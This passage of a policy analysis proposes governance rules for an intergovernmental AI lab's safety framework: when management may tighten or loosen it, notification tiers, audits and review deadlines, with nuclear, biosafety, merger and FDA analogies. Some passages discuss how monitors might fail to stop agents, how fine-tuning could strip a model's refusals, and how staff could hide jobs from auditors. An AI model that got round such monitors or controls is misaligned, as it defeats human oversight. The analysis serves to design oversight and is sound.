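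The rest of OpenAI's revision loosened the framework in some ways and tightened it in others. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also loosened the framework by moving political manipulation out of it and into the company's terms of service. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as introducing "stronger requirements".

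A joint lab has less reason than a company to lower its safeguards when competitors do, because the governments that own it can regulate rival developers in their own countries. They have less power over developers elsewhere, so they may sometimes decide to accept more risk to keep up. That is a political choice, and the Council should make it. A clause that lets Management lower safeguards when a competitor does would delegate that choice in advance.

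### How treaties update technical rules

Treaties that regulate technology usually have a quick way to change the numbers and lists in them. Three examples show the range.

| Rule | Who can change it | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Production limits in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances | The members, by consensus if possible; otherwise by two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months after formal notice, for every member |
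| Chemical lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention | The members; a change that the executive council recommends passes unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides | 180 days after notice of approval |
| Compute threshold in the EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' ministers object within three months, which either can extend to six | After the objection period |

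Members of the Montreal Protocol have used adjustments to speed up the phase-out of chemicals they already controlled. In 1992 they brought forward the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996, without waiting for national parliaments to ratify the change. They need an amendment to control a new substance, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. The rule suggested earlier for changing the reserved list similarly distinguishes between numbers and items.

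The chemical weapons procedure would be too slow for AI. Members first changed the lists in November 2019, when they added Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. Even without an objection, the two waiting periods total about nine months. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall almost fourfold in that time.

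The AI Act's method is quicker, and the Commission can use it to raise or lower the threshold. In a joint lab, the equivalent would let Management loosen a rule unless the Council objected in time. Governments that were busy or missed the notice would lose a protection they never agreed to give up. None of these three procedures treats loosening differently from tightening. A joint lab should treat them differently, for the same reason that Management can withdraw a model without a vote but may need one to bring it back.

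### Tighten at once, loosen by vote

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. A joint lab's director should be able to do the same without waiting for seven governments. The rule could read:

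1. The safety framework is every document, whatever its name, that sets the lab's danger thresholds, tests, safeguards or exceptions. The Council approves the first version.
2. Management may tighten the framework at once and must tell the Council within 24 hours. A change is a tightening only if it allows nothing that the old text prohibited and drops no test, safeguard or report that the old text required.
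3. Any other change needs the votes of two-thirds of the members. If a proposal does both, Management may adopt the tightening and submit the rest.
4. Management may replace a test without a vote if independent testers confirm that every reference model that reached the old threshold also reaches the new one.
5. A waiver counts as a loosening, even for one model on one day. If following a rule would put people in immediate danger, Management may waive it once, for up to seven days, and must tell the Council within 24 hours.
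6. Management sends the Council every interpretation of the framework and every finding on whether the lab has crossed a threshold. If a member disputes one, the stricter reading applies until the Council votes.
7. A tightening that Management adopts alone expires within 12 months unless the Council makes it permanent. A loosening expires within 12 months unless the Council renews it.

Item 1 is broad because companies spread their rules over several documents, and if the Council controlled only one, Management could put a new exception in another. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets laws in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

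Item 2 mentions tests because banning them can look like a stricter safety policy but make the lab less safe. If Management prohibited all hacking tests, fewer models might attack outside systems by accident, but staff would no longer know which models were capable of such attacks.

### Ways around the rule

#### Changes that do both

Four of Anthropic's eight revisions tightened some rules and loosened others, so mixed revisions will be common. Management could package a popular new safeguard with a longer interval between tests. Under item 3, the safeguard would start immediately and the longer interval would wait for a vote. Five of Anthropic's revisions would have needed a vote under this rule, or seven if the unclear ones counted. That is about two a year, which a Council can manage.

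Some changes tighten safeguards in one respect and loosen them in another, and the two parts are hard to separate. Suppose a new filter blocks 99 of 100 test attacks, compared with 95 for the old one, but misses one attack that the old filter caught. Replacing the old filter would count as a loosening, although the new one is better overall. The lab could run both filters until the Council votes, but answers would be slower and more harmless requests would be refused.

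#### New test methods

Changing a test can make a safety threshold stricter or looser even if its number stays the same. Suppose the framework restricts any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If the testers allow ten attempts per task, the model will solve about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9^10) and will be restricted. If they allow only one, it will solve about 10% and will not be restricted.

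Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy, although the policy's wording could be read as requiring an update first. It considered the new tasks better and the risk minimal, but nobody outside the company would have had a vote on the change if the new tasks had been worse.

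Anthropic later stopped naming specific tests in its policy because the most accurate ones change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. That is a good reason not to send every new test to ministers. Item 4 instead relies on comparing reference models' scores on the old and new tests. Suppose five models score 20, 35, 48, 55 and 70 on the old test and 10, 22, 33, 41 and 58 on a harder new one. If the old threshold was 50, the new one can be at most 41, because the model that scored 55 must still reach it. A cautious tester would set it just above 33, in case a future model scores between 33 and 41.

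#### Waivers

A waiver leaves the text of the framework unchanged, so it may never appear in a change log. Management might skip a test because a customer needs the model by Friday, then do it again the next month. Item 5 treats a waiver as a loosening, with an exception for real emergencies. A lost contract would not qualify, but if criminals are exploiting a flaw in the lab's service, Management shouldn't have to leave users exposed while it completes two weeks of routine tests on the repair.

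#### Reinterpretation

Staff can also change a rule by reinterpreting it. Anthropic's policy lets a designated officer make judgement calls on interpretation, which any workable policy needs, but a lot can depend on these calls. For example, the policy treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In a risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report.

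On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in a filing for its share sale that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covered a single model and the filing covered the company's overall pace. But a less candid developer could have used the same wording to wait for more data. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under Item 6, a finding that the threshold had been met would go straight to the Council.

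Under this item, a member could dispute harmless interpretations to slow the lab down, since the stricter reading applies until the dispute is settled. The Council should therefore be able to settle ordinary disputes by simple majority and reserve the two-thirds vote for interpretations that allow something the lab has previously treated as prohibited.

### Rules that pile up

The main objection to this rule is that restrictions will accumulate if they are easy to add and hard to remove. Suppose Management adds six restrictions a year, two of each year's six turn out to be useless, and the Council never repeals any. After five years the lab will have ten useless restrictions. If each takes up 1% of the researchers' time, they will waste about 10% of their time. Management may also hesitate to tighten a rule in an emergency if it needs approval from five out of seven governments to undo the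 change.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. After its first year under the policy, it concluded that it needed more flexibility. It had found that evaluating models every three months pushed staff to test often instead of improving their methods, and that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. If every such correction had needed a Council's approval, the lab might have used poor tests for longer.

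Expiry dates would solve much of this problem. If useless restrictions lapse after a year, the lab in the example has only two at any time, which take up 2% of the researchers' time. Management can set an earlier date for a measure it is unsure about. A useful restriction is unlikely to disappear because the Council was slow, since Management can adopt it again the same day. Management should have to give fresh reasons when it does this, or staff will renew old rules out of habit. The seven-day limit on restrictions that affect some members more than others should still apply.

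When a loosened rule expires, the stricter rule returns and Management has to show what happened while the rule was relaxed. For example, if the Council allowed longer gaps between tests, it could check whether the delayed tests found dangerous abilities that tests on the original schedule would have caught sooner.

The protections in the Council's original framework shouldn't expire. If they did, and renewal needed five votes out of seven, three governments could remove a safeguard by refusing to renew it.

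## Notification tiers and exemptions for routine work

Most of a lab's work needs no vote, but the Council will want to hear about some of it. A drafter can sort the work into four tiers by what Management has to do before starting it.

| Tier | What Management does | If nobody on the Council's side responds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve first | Submits a file and waits for a vote | The work doesn't start | A training run above 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
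| Notify and wait | Sends a notice and waits until a deadline | The work starts at the deadline | A run of 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Notify and proceed | Starts and sends a notice the same day | The work continues | A model update well within the approved limits |
| Record only | Logs the work | The work continues | A robot-vision experiment on a few chips |

The record-only tier is the lab's de minimis exemption. Staff should still make the log entry before they start. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that if someone logs an objection after a decision, the record can't show that the objection could have changed anything. A small experiment needs only one line giving the size of the job, the tier, the reason for choosing that tier and a name.

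Ministers won't read notices themselves, so the Council needs a small technical office that can read them, pause the work and move any item to a stricter tier.

The EU AI Act's two-week notice to the European Commission is an example of notify and proceed, since training may continue in the meantime. The two weeks can start before a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, if the developer already knows that it will. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class on its own initiative. If EFAI also used 10^25 FLOP as its cut-off for notices to the Council, its staff could prepare both notices together.

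### How the NIH sorts genetic experiments

The NIH Guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health first issued nearly 50 years ago, sort experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) and synthetic DNA into categories. Each research institution has its own biosafety committee, so the agency sees only a few of the experiments.

| Category | Example | What has to happen |
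|---|---|---|
| III-A | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need against it, if it isn't known to acquire the resistance naturally | The NIH director and the local committee approve first, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| III-B | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | An NIH office and the local committee approve first |
| III-C | Putting engineered genes into a human volunteer | The local committee and any other regulators approve first |
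| III-D | Engineering a virus that causes disease | The local committee approves first |
| III-E | Engineering harmless bacteria | The scientist registers the work on starting it, and the committee reviews it afterwards |
| III-F | Using an exact copy of a DNA sequence from a single natural source | Nothing |

An experiment that fits no other category falls into III-E, so the committee at least hears about it. A lab should use the same default, because exempting unlisted work would let new kinds of experiments go unreported while they are still poorly understood.

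When an experiment fits both an exemption and another category, the guidelines also let the exemption override III-D and III-E, but never the three strictest categories. An AI lab needs a similar rule because a small job can be dangerous. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion active weights on a million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, around a millionth of a 10^24 FLOP cut-off, and may be enough to remove the model's refusals. An exemption based on size should therefore never override the triggers for hazardous results, internal permissions or weights.

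Experiments can also move to a less strict category. If the NIH office finds that a proposal is essentially the same as one the director has already approved, and no new safety information has emerged, the scientist doesn't need the director's approval again. A Council could let its office clear repeat training runs in the same way, which would reduce the number of votes without requiring a new exemption.

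### The nuclear rule for plant changes

A lab's model updates resemble changes to a nuclear plant, because in both cases the authorities have already approved an earlier version. Under the US regulation 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's operator may alter the plant or its procedures, or run a test, without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator needs permission only if the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. Most of these criteria compare the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its engineers have analysed.

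The left column below states in plain words the criteria from eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule. The right column adapts them to an AI lab.

| A plant needs approval if a change would | A lab would need approval if a change would |
|---|---|
| Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | Make a listed failure, such as an agent leaving its test environment, more than minimally more frequent |
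| Make important safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction | Make a monitor, filter or access control more than minimally likelier to fail |
| Make an analysed accident's consequences more than minimally worse | Let a listed failure reach more people or computer systems |
| Make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse | Remove the backup for a monitor, so that its failure does more damage |
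| Make a new type of accident possible | Make a new type of failure possible, for example by connecting a model to factory robots |
| Make equipment malfunction with a new result | Make a safeguard fail in a new way |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Exceed or alter a limit in the Council's approval, such as the number of users |
| Depart from the method of analysis behind the safety report | Replace a safety test, unless the new one is stricter or gives essentially the same results |

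A lab needs approval for a change that makes a safeguard fail in a new way, even if the change otherwise improves it. For example, new monitoring software might run faster and catch 91% of planted violations instead of 90%, but let agents carry on when it crashes, whereas the old software stopped them all.

The translation depends on a good baseline. If the lab's safety report doesn't list the failures its safeguards are meant to prevent, staff can't tell whether a failure is new or has become more frequent. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that even leading labs can't yet write a report as dependable as a nuclear plant's. The Council should therefore approve a list of failures along with each model, and treat any failure missing from the list as new.

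### How well plants have judged their own changes

Plant staff first screen each change to see whether it could harm the plant's safety functions. If it could, they write a full evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) cites agency estimates of about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year. The eight criteria alone lead to about one licence amendment application per site every ten years. At a site with one reactor, that is about one application for every 4,750 screenings.

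The rule clearly keeps routine changes away from the regulator. It is harder to tell whether the plants classify those changes correctly, because the audit examined the NRC's oversight and gives no error rate for the plants. NRC inspectors check samples of the plants' paperwork. In one case, a plant decided that a new flood outlet needed no full evaluation, and the inspectors agreed.

The auditors found that the inspectors themselves struggled with the phrase "more than minimal". One with over ten years of experience had to consult the original rulemaking documents to work out what it meant. The NRC staff in charge of the rule considered the guidance the best in existence and knew of complaints only about digital controls. Some experienced inspectors had received no formal training on the rule since they qualified.

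The best-known failure under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets nuclear plants make some changes without prior NRC approval, was at San Onofre in California. The plant's operator relied partly on the rule when it replaced the steam generators in two reactors. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use, and neither reactor ran again. A prior review might also have missed the design flaw, but the NRC still promised more training and better internal procedures afterward. An AI lab could make the same kind of mistake if it put a newly trained model behind an existing product and called it an update. New weights from a separate training run should count as a new model, even if the product keeps its name.

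The NRC wants to make the rule more flexible. In July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators use calculated probabilities of core damage and radioactive release to show that an increase in risk is minimal. An operator could also switch to a new method of analysis without asking for approval, if the NRC had already approved the operator's process for validating such methods. The agency argues that computing has improved so much since 1999 that the current rule discourages better analysis. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

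An AI lab can't copy the proposal on probabilities yet, because nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that a model will cause a disaster. It can instead define "minimal" with measured rates, such as the share of planted violations that its monitors miss. For a lab, approving the validation process is more practical than voting on each test, because the tests change too often.

### A year's work under two sets of triggers

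Suppose a lab runs 20,000 training jobs and makes 40 model updates a year. All numbers here are illustrative. A cautious drafter might choose the broad triggers below, while the narrow ones follow the limits suggested so far. No job in the example sets off any other trigger.

| Work | Number a year | Broad triggers | Narrow triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs below 10^22 FLOP | 19,000 | Notify and proceed | Record only |
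| Jobs from 10^22 to 10^24 | 980 | Notify and wait | Record only |
| Jobs from 10^24 to 10^25 | 16 | Approve first | Notify and proceed |
| Jobs from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 3 | Approve first | Notify and wait |
| Jobs above 3 × 10^25 | 1 | Approve first | Approve first |
| Updates well within the approved limits | 30 | Approve first | Notify and proceed |
| Updates that use up over half of an allowed margin | 6 | Approve first | Notify and wait |
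| Material changes | 4 | Approve first | Approve first |

The next table adds up the staff time for both the lab and the Council's office. An approval takes 400 hours because it involves safety tests, a written file and experts in several countries.

| Tier | Time per item | Items, broad | Hours, broad | Items, narrow | Hours, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve first | 400 hours | 60 | 24,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
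| Notify and wait | 20 hours | 980 | 19,600 | 9 | 180 |
| Notify and proceed | 1 hour | 19,000 | 19,000 | 46 | 46 |
| Record only | 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 19,980 | 333 |
| Audit of 500 records | 30 minutes | – | 0 | – | 250 |
| Total | | 20,040 | 62,600 | 20,040 | 2,809 |

If a person works 1,600 hours a year, the broad triggers would require 39 people and the narrow ones fewer than two. The broad triggers would also send the Council 60 files a year, about five times as many as ministers can study properly. The 19,000 one-hour notices alone would require 12 people. Even if staff cut each notice to six minutes, the notices would take 1,900 hours, nearly as long as all five approvals under the narrow triggers.

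Under the narrow triggers, nobody on the Council's side sees 19,980 of the jobs unless an auditor picks them. A random sample of 500 is good at catching careless mistakes. If staff have put 1% of the jobs in the wrong tier, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Deliberate evasion is much harder to catch this way. If a team has hidden five jobs, the sample has only about a 12% chance of including any of them. That chance rises to about 77% if the hidden jobs are between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the auditors take half their sample from that range.

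Audits can also shrink over time. A package of revisions to the NRC's routine inspections included checking the minimum number of samples instead of the nominal number. The Council should set the sample size, so that neither Management nor a busy audit office can reduce it.

### Small steps that add up

Staff can avoid a stricter tier by splitting a project. The rule that adds up the parts of a training run covers split runs, but a series of small changes to a safeguard needs its own rule.

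When the nuclear rule was under revision, NRC staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the remaining gap to the regulatory guideline. The agency's advisers thought the staff had not properly justified the figure, and asked how the NRC would manage a series of such changes. Their concern was reasonable, because if every change takes 10% of what remains, seven changes use up more than half of the original gap and 22 use up 90%, though each would count as minimal.

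Under the NIH Guidelines, some experiments need only a notice if they use no more than two-thirds of a virus's genome. All viruses in the same family count as identical for this limit, so a scientist can't claim to be below it by combining half of one virus's genome with half of a close relative's.

An AI lab can extend the rule suggested for readable reasoning to every safeguard: "Management assesses each change together with all other changes since the Council's last approval."

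### Notices nobody reads

Nuclear operators must send the NRC a summary of the changes they made without approval at least every two years. The inspector general's office reported that the agency would stop reviewing these summaries in October 2016, though operators would still have to send them. Some headquarters staff believed the regional offices would take over, but the regional staff had heard nothing official. NRC managers considered inspections sufficient. They may have been right, since a summary that can arrive two years after a change can't prevent it, but in that case the NRC had little reason to keep requiring the summaries.

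In the example, the Council's office would get about one notice a week (55 a year) under the narrow triggers and about 80 every working day under the broad ones. Reducing the number of notices is therefore the most useful remedy, though a standard form also helps. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) accompanies a required template for reporting accidents, and a lab could use a similar one for notices, with the possible harm and any change to a safeguard at the top.

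A named person in the office should sign for each notice within a few days. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have labs publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. If the office reads 55 notices a year and never changes anything, either the lab's judgement is excellent or the office isn't paying attention. Auditors can find out which by planting errors in the notices, as they would to test the employees who check agents' logs. If the office catches the errors but has had no reason to question a type of notice for two years, the Council can move that type of work to the record-only tier.

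### Notifying too much to be safe

Researchers who aren't sure which tier applies have good reason to choose the stricter one, since an unnecessary notice is unlikely to get them into trouble. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises, "If you are unsure in which category your experiments fall, register them." This is sensible for one university, where a local committee reads the forms. But in the example, if staff sent notices for a tenth of the record-only jobs, the extra 2,000 notices would take as much time as the five approvals.

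A lab that is unsure which tier applies to its work should be able to get an advance ruling. The NIH office makes this kind of decision when a local biosafety committee asks whether an experiment with drug resistance needs the director's approval. The committee can answer easy questions itself. A lab's safety team could also answer the easy questions and send the rest to the Council's office. The stricter tier should apply until that office answers.

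All staff should be able to search every ruling, with secret details removed. If the office rules that training a small model on a covered model's translations needs a notice, the next team with the same question can look up the answer. Staff who describe their work honestly and follow a ruling shouldn't be punished if the ruling turns out to be wrong, or they will go back to filing notices for everything.

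### Exemptions that grow

A fixed exemption covers more powerful work every year. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, within two years jobs that need only a log entry would produce models as capable as the ones that now require a vote.

Lowering the cut-off for notices every year adds much less work than lowering the one for votes. Reducing the notice cut-off from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 might move 100 of the example's jobs from "record only" to "notify and proceed", which would take 100 hours. The clause could make this automatic: "The record-only limit falls to one-sixth after 12 months unless the Council sets another figure." Before the Council decides, independent testers should examine the most capable models from exempt jobs. If those models are still weak, the limit can stay the same.

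Only the Council should be able to add exemptions. The NIH director can exempt a class of experiments that poses no significant risk, but only after giving the public notice and a chance to comment. A lab can't always consult the public without revealing secrets, but it could ask its outside testers for written objections.

Exemptions can also go out of date when they depend on a particular technique. The NIH Guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic DNA, so they don't cover every experiment with a dangerous natural microbe. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary requirements for low-risk research. If a lab had exempted "fine-tuning" because fine-tuning once made only small changes to a model, the exemption would now cover large reinforcement learning runs that staff described as fine-tuning.

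## Review deadlines and what happens when they pass

If the Council meets every six months and requests arrive at random, a request will wait three months on average and up to six. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 in June. A lab working at that pace could finish a new model before the Council had discussed the last one.

Unevenly spaced meetings make the average wait longer. If the Council meets in March and June, the gaps are three and nine months. More requests arrive during the longer gap, so the average wait is (3² + 9²) / (2 × 12), or 3.75 months.

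Reviewers also need time to read the file. The table assumes a four-week review, after which the request waits for the next vote.

| Who votes | Review | Average wait for a vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full Council, every six months | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 17 weeks |
| A standing committee, every two weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Members in writing, by the end of the review | 4 weeks | None | 4 weeks |

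A standing committee consists of officials who can vote on behalf of their governments between ministers' meetings. If one government isn't ready, the request is delayed by two weeks instead of six months. The statutes must give the committee the power to decide, or it will only add another step. Voting in writing is faster still, but members don't hear each other's objections, so any member should be able to ask for a meeting.

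### What silence can mean

Faster voting doesn't help if governments don't vote. The statutes therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.

If a request is approved automatically when the Council misses the deadline, Management benefits because it can plan around a fixed date. So does a minister who wants a release to go ahead without having voted for it. But an overworked Council could end up approving requests that nobody has read. If a missed deadline means refusal, the rule helps any government that wants to block a request without giving a reason. If the request goes to a higher body, the decision stays open, and whoever has the most influence over that body benefits. Heads of government can settle disputes that their officials couldn't, but they won't have time for many.

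The rule also has to cover cases where a single member doesn't answer. Suppose approval needs five of seven votes and all seven governments favour a request, but each has only a 70% chance of answering in time. If a missing vote counts as a no, the request will fail about 35% of the time. NATO avoids this with its "silence procedure", under which a draft decision passes unless a member objects by the deadline. But counting silence as consent can let a request pass when a majority opposes it. If four of the seven governments oppose a request and three objections are needed to stop it, the same 70% chance of answering means it will pass about 35% of the time.

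### Timetables for mergers and foreign investment

Regulators who review company deals face the same problem, and their laws set detailed timetables. The EU's Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) bars companies from completing a large merger until the European Commission clears it. The first phase lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens a second phase of 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer concessions late. Extensions can add up to 20 working days. The longest possible review is 160 working days, or 32 weeks, not counting pauses.

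If the European Commission misses a deadline, the merger counts as cleared. The risk is limited because most mergers are harmless. Companies notified 9,349 mergers between 1990 and August 2024, and the Commission cleared 8,367 of them in the first phase, according to *EU competition law in a nutshell*.

The same regulation has a different default when a member state asks to take over a merger review from the Commission. If the Commission has neither answered nor taken certain preparatory steps within 65 working days, despite a reminder, the case goes to that state.

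Under American merger law, the passing of a review deadline does not count as approval. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 usually requires companies planning a large merger to notify two federal agencies and wait 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies generally wait until 30 days after they have supplied it. They may then merge unless a court stops them, but the agencies can still sue later to undo the deal.

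CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, checks whether foreign investments threaten national security. It has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation. In 2018, Congress lengthened the review from 30 days and added one possible 15-day extension, according to the US Treasury's *FAQs on Updates to Part 800*. The extension requires "extraordinary circumstances", which the Code of Federal Regulations (*31 CFR 800.508*, 2020) defines as a force majeure event or a need to protect national security. If the committee's members can't agree whether to recommend blocking the deal, the case goes to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take 120 days.

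| System | First stage | Second stage | If the reviewer does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU mergers | 25 or 35 working days | 90 or 105 working days, plus up to 20 | The merger counts as cleared |
| US mergers | Usually 30 days | Usually until 30 days after the companies supply the information | The companies may merge, but the agencies can still sue |
| US foreign investment | 45 days | 45 days, plus up to 15 | A deadlocked case goes to the President |

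When a review deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. In EU merger review, the period starts on the working day after the Commission receives complete information. It stops if, through a company's fault, the Commission has to demand information by formal decision or order an inspection. In July 2025 the EU's General Court applied similar logic to the 15 working days in which a national authority can ask the Commission to take a case. According to Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*, the court held that this period starts only once the authority has received enough relevant information, even if it already knew about the merger.

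### Do deadlines make decisions worse?

The best evidence on review deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return it has promised to review 90% of new drugs within a target time, currently six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

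Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether this speed led to more safety problems. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In their original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a safety withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3% of the others.

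The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified drugs could change the result considerably.

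A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after the deadline moved to ten. This shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

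The same study examined the safety of 337 drugs. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the others. An independent study by Downing and colleagues (2017), summarised in the PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, also found more safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline.

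FDA officials found no such link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new black-box warnings. Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials* that how close an approval came to its target date predicted neither outcome. The officials had an interest in the answer, and their sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

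Reviewers also rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of US approvals came in December, about twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December review. Faster approval could still have helped patients overall if regulators were usually too cautious, but the data couldn't show whether they were.

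Deadlines clearly change when regulators decide, and they probably make some decisions worse, though how much worse is uncertain. Part of the reason may be that people notice a missed deadline immediately, while a bad approval can go undiscovered for years. A Council would face the same temptation to rush an approval to meet a deadline. It needs a way to get more time for difficult cases and a way to correct approvals it gave in a hurry.

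### A default that depends on reversibility

The right default depends on how much harm an act could do before the lab ended it. Let p be the chance that the act is harmful, h the damage per day, t the number of days before someone notices the harm and ends it, and D the cost of waiting longer for a decision. Silence should approve the act only if

p × h × t < D

In the earlier example, a flaw causes €500 million of damage if the model runs on the lab's servers and €10 billion if the lab has published the weights. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the expected damage is €5 million for server access and €100 million for publication. If further delay would cost €20 million and the government hasn't decided by the deadline, the lab should be allowed to offer server access but not to publish the weights.

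Ministers can't estimate p and h for every file, so the statutes need a simpler test. The clause below covers decisions that would otherwise wait indefinitely for the Council's vote:

1. Within three working days of receiving a file, the Council's office accepts it as complete or lists everything missing from a published checklist. If it does neither, the file counts as complete.
2. The Council decides within 20 working days of receiving a complete file. It may extend this once, by up to 10 working days, and must give its reasons.
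3. If the deadline passes without a decision, Management may carry out a reversible act within the limits stated in the file. Any other act stays prohibited, and the request goes to the members' ministers, who vote within 10 working days. If they don't decide either, the request fails.
4. An act is reversible if Management can end it within 24 hours, if no copy of the weights would leave the lab's control, and if it appears on a list of reversible acts that the Council has approved.
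5. Approval by silence lasts 90 days. The Council may withdraw it at any time, and it ends at once if the file was false or left out something important.
6. Silence never permits the lab to loosen its safety framework, start a military programme that needs a vote, or resume work after a safety stop.

Item 5 fills a possible gap in the EU merger rules. The rules let the Commission revoke a clearance based on false information, but they refer to decisions the Commission "took". A company could argue that a clearance by silence was never a decision and so cannot be revoked.

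The list in item 4 prevents Management from deciding for itself what it can undo. Without the list, Management could call a public release a "preview" and claim it was reversible.

| Request | Can the lab undo it? | If the Council is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | The run starts |
| Open a model to 20,000 customers | Mostly | The stage starts, with that cap |
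| Open the model to the public | Only in part | The request goes to ministers |
| Send an encrypted copy of the weights to a ministry | No | The request goes to ministers |

#### The training run

The lab can stop a training run and delete the weights, so a run at a secure site belongs on the list. If a 52-day run on 10,000 chips starts by default and the Council refuses it on day 13, the lab loses about €6 million of computing time at €2 per GPU hour. By day 45 the loss would be almost €22 million, and ministers might approve a doubtful model rather than explain the waste. The Council's office should therefore put an unanswered file back on the agenda within two weeks. If a checkpoint shows that the model is stronger than forecast, training stops under the earlier rule, and under item 6 it cannot restart just because the Council has not answered.

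An annual computing plan needs a different default, because treating silence as approval would clear a whole year of runs at once. When the EU starts a year without a budget, its institutions can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. A lab could likewise continue at last year's rate of computation, but any large run not in last year's plan would need its own file.

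#### The staged release

If the government misses its review deadline, the lab should be allowed to start only the first stage of its release plan, which reaches the fewest people. Even then, independent testers should first have to confirm that the model meets the safety framework.

Customers who depend on the model could also lose access if an approval expires after 90 days. The lab should tell them that their access is provisional, and hospitals and other essential services shouldn't start using the model until the Council has voted.

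#### The transfer of weights

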